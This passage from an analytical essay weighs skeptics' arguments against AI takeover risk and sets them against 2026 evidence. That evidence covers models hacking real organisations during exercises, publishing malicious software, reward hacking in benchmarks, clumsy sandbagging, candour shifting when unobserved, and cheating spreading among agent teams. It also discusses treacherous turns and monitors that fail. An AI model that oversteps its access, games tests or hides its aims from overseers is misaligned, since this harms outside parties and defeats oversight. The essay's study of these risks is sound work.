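Skeptics also have trouble supplying the missing steps. gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. Naam argues that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor just as intelligent. Naam's arithmetic also contradicts his own example. If a team at level 1 has built an AI at level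 2, it has managed a difficulty of 4. An AI with twice the team's ability should manage a difficulty of 8, and so reach level 2.8. On these assumptions, later generations would approach level 4 and go no further, but few people would be reassured by a limit four times the intelligence of an entire research team.

### Physical limits

Walsh also points out that nothing can travel faster than light, and that nobody can know a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time or predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Any thinking machine has to obey these laws. Yampolskiy made the same point in earlier work, citing physicists and computer scientists who calculated the ultimate limits of computation from the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity.

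Walsh accepts that the limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than those on a brain. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, while relativity limits a machine's signals to the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, or three million times as fast. That does not mean a machine could think three million times as well, but the speed of light is a poor reason to expect machines to stop near the human level. Yampolskiy answers that physical limits may be too distant to matter in practice. He also speculates that physical constants might change during the process, but his answer does not depend on this.

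Intelligence may also have limits that come from its own complexity, not directly from physics. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number. Among primates, a species' brain size correlates with the size of its social groups, which suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. The analogy to machines is weak because, if the limit depends on brain size, a machine that can add hardware may be able to raise it. People also get around the limit through governments and companies, which coordinate millions who have never met.

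### What a machine can learn by thinking

Dietterich and Horvitz noted the lack of formal work on self-improvement, and Benthall (2015) supplied some in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He argues that becoming more intelligent in any field includes getting better at predicting what happens in it. If prediction is very hard to improve, an AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself.

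His model is an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

Here *H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. The prior, P(*H*), is the probability the agent gave the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(*H* | *D*) is the probability it should give it afterwards. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads three times in four, and the agent starts by thinking these equally likely. It then sees three heads in a row. A biased coin does this with probability 27/64 and a fair one with probability 8/64, so the probability that the coin is biased rises to 27/35, or 77%. Any other answer is a mistake, and the agent cannot improve on 77% by thinking harder, because the three tosses contain no more information.

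Benthall lists four ways in which such an agent could predict better:

| Improvement | Limit | How hard it is for the agent to improve itself |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating more accurately | A perfect calculation | Impossible once it reaches the limit |
| Calculating faster | The hardware | Impossible once it reaches the limit |
| Starting from a better prior | The true prior | Impossible |
| Getting better data | None | Unknown, because it depends on the environment |

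The limits on accuracy and speed stop a machine only once it reaches them, and Benthall does not estimate how far away they are. Exact Bayesian calculation can be intractable, so real systems approximate it and may have a lot of room for improvement. The claim about the prior is true by definition, because Benthall uses the word for whatever the agent has not learned from data. But a company can train several designs, see which predicts best, and use that design for its next model. Although this counts as learning from data in Benthall's terms, the next model still starts out better.

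The biggest omission is how the agent gets its data. Benthall leaves this to the environment because an agent has to interact with the world to learn more about it, and he suspects that new data and hardware become harder to find as the agent improves. But intelligence affects how much an agent learns from each observation. A person can find a secret number between 1 and 1,048,576 with 20 yes-or-no questions by halving the possibilities each time, while guessing one number after another takes about half a million questions on average. Good experiments similarly give more information than bad ones, and designing them takes intelligence.

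Benthall's abstract calls concern about this kind of catastrophe "misplaced", but near the end of the paper he calls his case "not a decisive argument" against an explosion. The second description is more accurate. His model shows that a machine sealed off from new data and hardware would eventually stop improving, but Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire resources. An advocate could also accept Benthall's practical conclusion that those who regulate computing hardware and data storage may have more influence over the outcome than those who design algorithms.

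### Limits in the wrong place

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote of "current understandings", and in 2026 AI systems changed some of them. Many supposed limits in computer science were unproven conjectures. An important one was the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. As Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes it. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes time 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than *n*.

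The refutation has no practical use so far. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* reports that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. Engineers have used other programs for years to solve many everyday problems of this type quickly, although theorists believed that the worst case takes exponential time. We can therefore learn little from the old conjecture or its refutation about what a machine can do with the problems it meets in practice.

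Matrix multiplication is a better test, because we now know its exact limit. A matrix is a table of numbers, and neural networks do most of their arithmetic by multiplying matrices. The product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries. The method taught in school uses *n* multiplications for each entry, or *n*<sup>3</sup> in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes only seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, since a method has to produce *n*<sup>2</sup> entries.

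By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI's AI-generated work brought it below 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October (Zhou, 2026, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*). Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the October result, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that holds over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

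For matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the numbers of operations are:

| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Best before September 2026 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| What many researchers had hoped for | 2 | 10<sup>12</sup> |

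AI therefore found a roughly fivefold saving that people had missed for more than fifty years, then proved that the further 32-fold saving many of them expected does not exist. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, recalls in his blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He had not expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

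Maier reports that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices exactly takes at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n*, not counting additions. For matrices with a million rows and columns, that is about 16 trillion, and a superintelligence could not use fewer. It could avoid the limit by accepting an approximate answer or using matrices that are mostly zeros, because the theorem covers neither. The new method does not make today's computers faster, because its saving ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

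On the same day OpenAI also settled how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method had needed about *N* log *N* operations for a signal of *N* points. Aaronson reports that the number of linear operations needed is close to *N* times the square root of log *N*, again with a matching lower limit. Here too the best human method could be improved, but only down to that limit. For a million points, the improvement is a factor of between four and five, ignoring constants.

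### A ceiling of unknown height

Walsh wrote that we have no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to the limit, but little reason to suppose the limit is far beyond it. How far the limit lies above human ability varies from task to task. Yampolskiy points out that checkers leaves no room for improvement because computers have solved it completely. Chess left a great deal of room to improve on the best human. For multiplying matrices with a million rows, people had already cut the work about 6,000-fold compared with the school method before AI cut it another fivefold.

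The theorem about matrices also limits only how efficiently anyone can multiply them, not how good a machine can become at finding algorithms or proving theorems. Skill at those tasks is closer to what Good and Bostrom meant by intelligence. A system that finds the best possible method for one task can move on to another.

Any limit on intelligence, however high, rules out endless growth and so contradicts the most extravagant accounts of the singularity. But Bostrom's argument requires only a machine enough more intelligent than people to overpower them, and such a machine could exist below the limit. To refute him by appealing to a limit, a skeptic would have to show that it is low for the tasks that matter, such as designing learning algorithms. Neither Dietterich and Horvitz nor Walsh attempted this. Yampolskiy and gwern show only that the known limits do not put the maximum near the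 human level, which is not evidence that it is high.

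## Would people notice and correct a dangerous AI in time?

Machines far more capable than people would be less dangerous if their makers could watch them develop and fix whatever went wrong. Agar expected the makers to do this. His argument depends on a period in which machines are capable enough to show bad aims but too clumsy to achieve them. It does not assume any limit on machine intelligence.

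### Agar's two statements

Agar accuses Bostrom of conflating two statements. Statement A is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of making humanity extinct, and that people could then do little about it. Statement B is only that people could do little if a superintelligence formed that goal. Only A is a reason to delay research, and it could be false even if B were nearly certain. If the chance that such a goal forms is 1%, and the chance that people then fail to stop it is 95%, the chance of disaster is still below 1%.

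Agar thinks that Bostrom's thought experiments support only B. Bostrom considers many ways to confine a superintelligence or give it good motives, and for each he imagines how the machine could get around it. Agar compares this to a strategy game against a vastly more intelligent player, which we should expect to lose however good our moves look to us. He adds that if this were the right way to see the problem, delaying AI would not help either, and people would have to abandon it altogether. Goertzel, who works on building AGI, made a similar complaint in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), where he wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discuss arguments that the worst case would be dire as if these had shown it to be likely.

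The distinction is sound. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence could have a hostile goal, which is no reason to expect one. But Bostrom also argues for A from the instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that machines with many different goals would have reason to take resources from people and resist interference. Agar notes that a machine might choose human extinction as a means to something else. So to defeat A, he has to show that people would notice and correct a wide range of bad goals, including goals that look harmless.

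### Batteries and a live Tyrannosaurus

Agar divides unsolved problems into those we can reasonably expect to solve and those we cannot. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Suppose that in January 2016 nobody could make a battery that would last 600 kilometres. Engineers still knew roughly how to find the solution, by continuing the work they were already doing. City planners could sensibly choose sites for charging stations assuming that ranges would grow. By contrast, no existing trend leads towards a time machine that could bring back a live Tyrannosaurus, so it would be odd to start building a cage for it.

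Agar puts the control problem with the batteries, which is why he opposes delaying AI research.

Two differences weaken the comparison. Battery engineers can measure the range of each new battery directly, but a test on a weak AI does not directly measure how a much stronger one will behave. Batteries also have no deadline. If the 600-kilometre battery arrives ten years late, drivers stop more often, but a solution to the control problem is useless if it arrives after the machine it was meant to control. Agar's claim that the solution will come from progress in AI does not establish that it will come in time. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that safety work has to mature faster than capabilities advance, and gave this as a reason to support a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing development. Slowing capabilities research does not have to slow safety research by the same amount.

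### Clumsy agents

Agar is optimistic because he thinks agency, the capacity to make plans about the world and carry them out, comes in degrees. He starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox: many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. A computer can beat any human at chess, but making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is very difficult for a robot. In animals, thinking evolved alongside acting. Computers developed differently, because people used them as tools and supplied the agency themselves.

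Agar uses IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of a clumsy agent. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. After the match, its opponents moved on to other things, and someone switched Watson off.

Agar argues that if agency arrives gradually, the first autonomous machines will be bad at achieving their goals, and people will notice what those goals are. A faulty cleaning robot might seek out and ram human-sized objects. A machine that researches the causes of cancer might form the goal of giving people cancer, but people would soon wonder why it was recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Agar allows that a clumsy machine might kill its operator by cutting off the air to her room, but argues that to start a nuclear war it would have to outwit the people who control the weapons,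 which requires detailed practical knowledge of how they think.

Turing suggested that engineers build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, and Agar extends this to moral education. Parents cannot guarantee that a child will not become a murderer, but they can correct cruelty when they see it. Engineers would have an advantage over parents because they could reprogram the machine. As the machines became more capable, they would also restrain one another, the way human communities restrain their violent members. Agar sees no reason to expect one AI to gain a decisive advantage if many develop side by side. He worries more about malevolent people who control a knowledgeable but clumsy AI. He thinks moral education would help there too, since a morally educated machine would refuse to kill for its owner.

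Agar concludes that AI research raises the risk of extinction by an unfriendly superintelligence from zero to low. He compares accepting this risk to going for a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for the benefits. The benefits of AI might include a system that keeps learning from the records of cancer patients and finds the best treatment for each. But a jogger risks only his own life, and Agar never says how low the risk from AI is. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths. Some benefits might justify that, but a reader would want to know the figure before agreeing.

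Agar was right that agency would grow by degrees, but ten years later it had grown unevenly. The Watson example suggested that practical clumsiness would protect people everywhere at once. In the tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, however, Claude models worked on a single exercise for between 10 and 34 hours. A system can therefore be an effective agent on a computer network before any robot can make coffee in a stranger's house.

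### Kruel on limited goals

Kruel had a different reason for doubting that an AI's goal would lead to disaster, which was that he thought a goal has to include limits. The makers of a paperclip-making AI that threatened humanity would have to be skilled enough to give it the power to take over the universe, yet forget to set bounds on time, space and energy. Kruel argued that a company that built a question-answering machine would want a good answer soon, such as one that was probably within 2 or 3% of the best. It would not want the machine to use the world's resources checking arithmetic for contradictions before it answered "what is 1 + 1?"

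He also denied that an AI would protect itself by default. He wrote of being turned off, "If an AI is not explicitly programmed to care about it ...".

The instrumental convergence thesis contradicts this. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it expects to make 1,000 if it keeps running but only 100 if someone turns it off today. Although its goal doesn't mention survival, it would make more paperclips by preventing the shutdown, as long as doing so reduced its output by fewer than 900. This applies to any machine that plans ahead and understands what the off switch does, whether or not a programmer mentioned the switch.

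Limiting an AI's goal can help, depending on what is limited. Suppose a machine's goal is to make just 100 paperclips by Friday, and there is a 5% chance that someone turns it off first. If it tries to make success as likely as possible, it still has a reason to disable the off switch, because that raises its chance from 95% towards 100%. It no longer has that reason if its makers tell it to stop taking precautions once success is 90% likely. Kruel is right that people can design a goal without dangerous side effects, but he is wrong about the default, because designers have to add indifference to the off switch. He also asks why an arbitrary mind should make paperclips quickly when it could wait for some to form by chance. But companies train systems to finish useful work, usually soon, rather than building arbitrary minds.

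Skilled developers also sometimes forget to specify limits. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude models attacked real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. None of the written instructions identified which systems belonged to the exercise or restricted where the models could look for the answer.

### The Sorcerer's Apprentice

Dietterich and Horvitz called this kind of failure the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" risk, after the story of an apprentice whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles per hour. They thought that in many stories of out-of-control superintelligence, people likewise fail to tell a machine properly how to behave.

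Dietterich and Horvitz's remedy was to build systems that work out what people intend instead of carrying out commands literally. Such a system would assess whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable. It would stop and "ask for directions" when needed, and it would always accept feedback. They also proposed a separate process that continually compares the system's behaviour with the designer's intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm if the two differ.

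An AI system can get a better result by asking its user before it acts. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that an action will do what the user wants, a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance that the action will cause damage of 200. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 on average. If asking reduces the value by 1, and the system then acts only when the user approves, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. But if the system wrongly estimates the chance of damage at only 0.1%, acting at once seems to be worth 9.79 and asking only 8.99, so it doesn't ask. The remedy therefore depends on the system counting harm to people as a loss and estimating the chance of harm accurately.

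Both conditions failed at times in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption. The model did not ask for guidance, though it went ahead much less often when Anthropic repeated parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

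Advocates also object more generally that a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested the effect of stating intentions outright by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no instruction about cheating, and 8.5% of the time under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Clearer instructions prevented most of the cheating, so Dietterich and Horvitz were right that poor instruction is a large part of the problem. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four responded to warnings by cheating more.

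### Programs that nobody wrote

Kruel thought that an AI could not hide a bad plan, because its makers would examine its goals at every stage and "lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection". He argued that an AI that improves itself must understand itself well enough to predict how its improved versions will behave. If it can, its makers can use the same methods to predict what it will do. Otherwise, it cannot know that its successors will pursue its goals.

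Agar similarly expected programmers, with the help of less autonomous AIs, to "rewrite any offending lines of code". Both pictured an AI as a program that people write. A language model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers called weights, which nobody chooses individually. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's output with the output its makers want, or scores that output, and then changes the weights slightly to make better output more likely. The makers can read every weight, but a typical weight affects many behaviours, and none is labelled as a goal.

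How an engineer would fix Agar's cleaning robot depends on whether its behaviour was programmed or learned. If a programmer had written its rules, the engineer could look for the one that picks human-sized objects as targets and delete it. If the robot had learned its behaviour, the engineer would retrain it, rewarding it for steering round people, and then test it. Passing the tests would show that the robot avoids people in rooms like the test rooms, but it might not avoid them elsewhere.

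Learned networks also offer a way out of Kruel's dilemma. AI companies build better models by training them and measuring the results, without fully understanding either the old models or the new ones. An AI could help build its successor in the same way, and then neither it nor its makers could read the successor's goals. Kruel's second point still partly applies. An AI that cared about its own goals would face a control problem of its own and might hesitate to build something stronger than itself, though this would slow only a cautious AI.

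People can get some insight into why a model acts as it does, since many models write out their reasoning before they act and researchers can study patterns of activity inside a network. Anthropic used both methods to investigate its incidents. In July the company reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its study of internal activity "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. The company also searched its training data for the origin of the faulty reasoning and found no single cause comparable to a faulty line of code.

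### The treacherous turn

Agar's argument holds only if a machine's bad aims show while it is still weak. In the scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, those aims stay hidden until people can no longer stop the machine.

How much a test reveals depends on how likely a hostile machine is to fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine is hostile, and that a friendly machine always passes. If a hostile machine is clumsy, as Agar imagined, and passes each test only half the time, five passes lower the chance that the machine is hostile from 10% to about 0.35%. If a hostile machine recognises every test and always passes, as Bostrom imagined, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the machine passes.

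The best answer on Agar's behalf is that deception is a skill, and machines should be bad at it before they are good at it. To carry out a treacherous turn, a machine needs a goal its makers did not intend, and it has to know when people are testing it, judge correctly when it has become strong enough, and make no revealing mistakes until then. A machine that tried this too early would probably give itself away. There is some evidence of a stage at which machines attempt deception but do it badly. Forkast reports that when the evaluation group Apollo tested a 2026 model for deliberate underperformance, the model tried to outguess the test but was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples.

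What people do after catching an AI in a clumsy deception is crucial. Training might remove the goal behind the deception, which would reduce the problem, or it might only teach the AI to avoid the behaviour that gave it away, in which case the next test's results will look better but be less informative. Parents have the same difficulty telling whether a child has stopped stealing or has only learned not to steal while they are watching.

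Anthropic reported signs that observation can affect how candid a model is. When the company questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is far from a hidden plan to seize power, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal actions or evade oversight during any of the four incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Nobody has reported a treacherous turn of the kind Bostrom described. But a successful one would leave no trace before it happened, so the lack of reports is much better evidence against clumsy deceivers than against skilful ones.

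### How soon people noticed

Anthropic's four incidents are a real test of Agar's expectation that people would notice a dangerous AI. In each, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its released products, as is usual in tests of hacking ability. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

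Anthropic learned of the incidents by searching old records. It disclosed three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January, and staff found it only in August, while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which the same Mythos model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access.

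These were the kind of clumsy harmful acts that Agar predicted, and people eventually noticed them. But seven months is a long time for a company not to recognise a break-in by its own model, and a more capable system with worse aims could do much more in that time. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but that another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

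Anthropic attributed the misbehaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that exercise from various points.

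The correction has partly worked. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both newer models first stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the result may not predict their behavior in the real world. Anthropic is also assessing its own products here, though it has given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

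*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post by a former doubter who works for an AI safety organisation, draws a stronger conclusion. The post is mainly about OpenAI's July incident, and its author writes that instrumental convergence "doesn't seem theoretical anymore". The claim has some support. Claude Mythos 5 also looked for money and access that nobody had given it in order to finish its exercise, as the thesis predicts. But it sought them for a task that people had set, and stayed within that task, so the incident is closer to the enchanted broom, which kept following its orders, than to a machine with a secret ambition.

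Most misbehaviour that users notice is much less serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents that, for example, did more than their users asked or destroyed data. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the complaints and severe in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cannot show how much misbehaviour users missed.

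### Cheating, from 0.8% to 62.8%

Researchers can measure cheating more systematically than serious incidents. "Reward hacking" means satisfying the test of success without doing the job properly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents reward hack in ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one run in which an agent that had to free shared storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

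Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each of 20 models' results over 25 scenarios. The figures below come from the tracker's pages and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
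| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The bottom of the table supports Agar, because a developer whose model cheats this often can hardly fail to notice the problem. The top shows that very capable models need not cheat much. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had cheated more than any public model METR had previously evaluated, according to Forkast. METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so the figures do not show how far the rate fell, but they suggest that developers can reduce it considerably. However, the rates in the table vary widely, and Agar's argument requires every developer of a powerful system to correct the problem, not just the most careful ones.

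Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that performed a million tasks like Gray Swan's would cheat in 8,000 of them. Rates also depend on the kind of task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models tried to get round the rules, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. Under ordinary instructions, more than a third of all passes by Kouremetis's models involved cheating.

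These tests measure whether a system does what its makers intended when a shortcut is available, not whether it wishes to harm anyone. A system must meet that condition before people can trust it with more. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. If that is typical, correcting small faults early is more important than people would judge from their immediate harm alone.

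### Whether a correction carries over

Agar's comparison with raising children depends on lessons learned in one situation carrying over to others. Parents do not have to forbid every cruel act separately. The evidence on whether AI training works this way is mixed.

Kutasov and colleagues reported an encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test required them to resist temptation, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Teaching the models reasons for behaving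 well therefore worked better than training them on the right answers, much as Agar's idea of moral education would suggest.

In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, since some methods can generalize well while most do not. Anthropic's study of biased reasoning is consistent with both. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the fault on a new test that was not used in training, but the newer models still misbehaved in the simulated incident.

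This is more progress than one would expect from Bostrom's picture of a hopeless game, and it has come from AI research, as Agar predicted. But a method that often works is enough only if people can fix the remaining failures afterwards. If a system were powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, they would need to know beforehand that its training would carry over to a situation they could never safely test.

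### Would AIs check one another?

Agar's last safeguard is a community of AIs that restrains its unfriendly members. If ten AIs watch a dangerous one, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing, the chance that none notices is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. If all ten are copies of one model and miss the same things, the chance that none notices is 50%. For the safeguard to work, at least one AI must also act on what it notices.

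*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. This was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it treated nobody else and discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

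Teams of agents usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, and only 1 and 5 points with two less capable ones. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. More capable models were therefore not reliably better or worse in teams, and how a model behaved on its own did not predict how a team of its copies would behave.

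On the sepsis task, the cause was mostly diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in safety, although this explanation worked less well for the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

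Srinivasan and colleagues found that these agents, all cooperative copies of the same model, often failed to notice and repair a danger in their joint work. They did not test the harder problem of whether a community of AIs would stop a hostile member. Agar's comparison with human communities is still useful here, because people restrain violent neighbours by appointing police and judges as well as by watching one another. The appointed safety lead plays a similar role on a small scale.

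Giving each agent a different user to serve creates other problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents share limited resources, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings, the separate agents did worse than one agent acting for everybody. With Claude Opus 5, they achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing budget, while the single agent achieved 64%. As the number of Claude Sonnet 5 agents rose from four to sixteen, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

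Some models' agents stopped or cut back others' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Paliskara and colleagues found that a team leader or explicit procedures often helped. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. They studied coordination rather than policing, but their results count against the idea that having more AIs automatically means more of them keep watch.

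The closest test of how a group responds to bad behaviour is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models to find out whether agents copy a teammate who cheats. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. Cheating also continued on a new problem with no examples of it in view, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted example cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

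In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating spread even though reviewers sometimes caught the offender, as Agar hoped they would. Cheating on a task is much less serious than trying to kill people, and models may be far less willing to copy an obviously murderous teammate. But anyone who relies on AIs to restrain one another would have to keep them from learning the behaviour they are supposed to stop.

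## Is superior intelligence enough to take power?

Even if nobody corrects a machine's bad aims in time, the machine still needs the means to act on them. Bostrom supplies these in the fourth step of his argument, where the superintelligence can take control of any resource on Earth. Kruel and Walsh thought that advocates take this step too quickly, because having a brilliant plan does not mean having the factories, workers or legal authority to carry it out.

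### A hundred experts against Rome

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel imagines sending 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists back in time to fight the Roman empire. The experts represent an AI's initial resources, their modern knowledge represents everything it could discover just by thinking, and Rome represents present-day society. Kruel also gives the experts machine guns, which represent the AI's supercomputer. He expects the Romans to adapt quickly and the experts to run out of ammunition. The experts may know how a cartridge works, but they cannot make more without chemical works and machine tools that Rome lacks. Kruel points out that even a smartphone takes a whole technological civilisation to produce.

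The example grants the AI a lead of nearly two thousand years in knowledge, but it is less generous in other ways. The experts arrive in a world without industry, whereas an AI would start in one with factories that accept orders by email. A closer comparison would be a Rome that already makes ammunition and sells it to anyone who can pay. The experts also fight all of Rome at once, when they might do better to offer one ambitious general their medicine, maps and explosives, and make themselves indispensable to him. Kruel also asks only whether the experts could win "easily", so they would fail his test if they took thirty years to gain control of the empire, even though the Romans would have lost.

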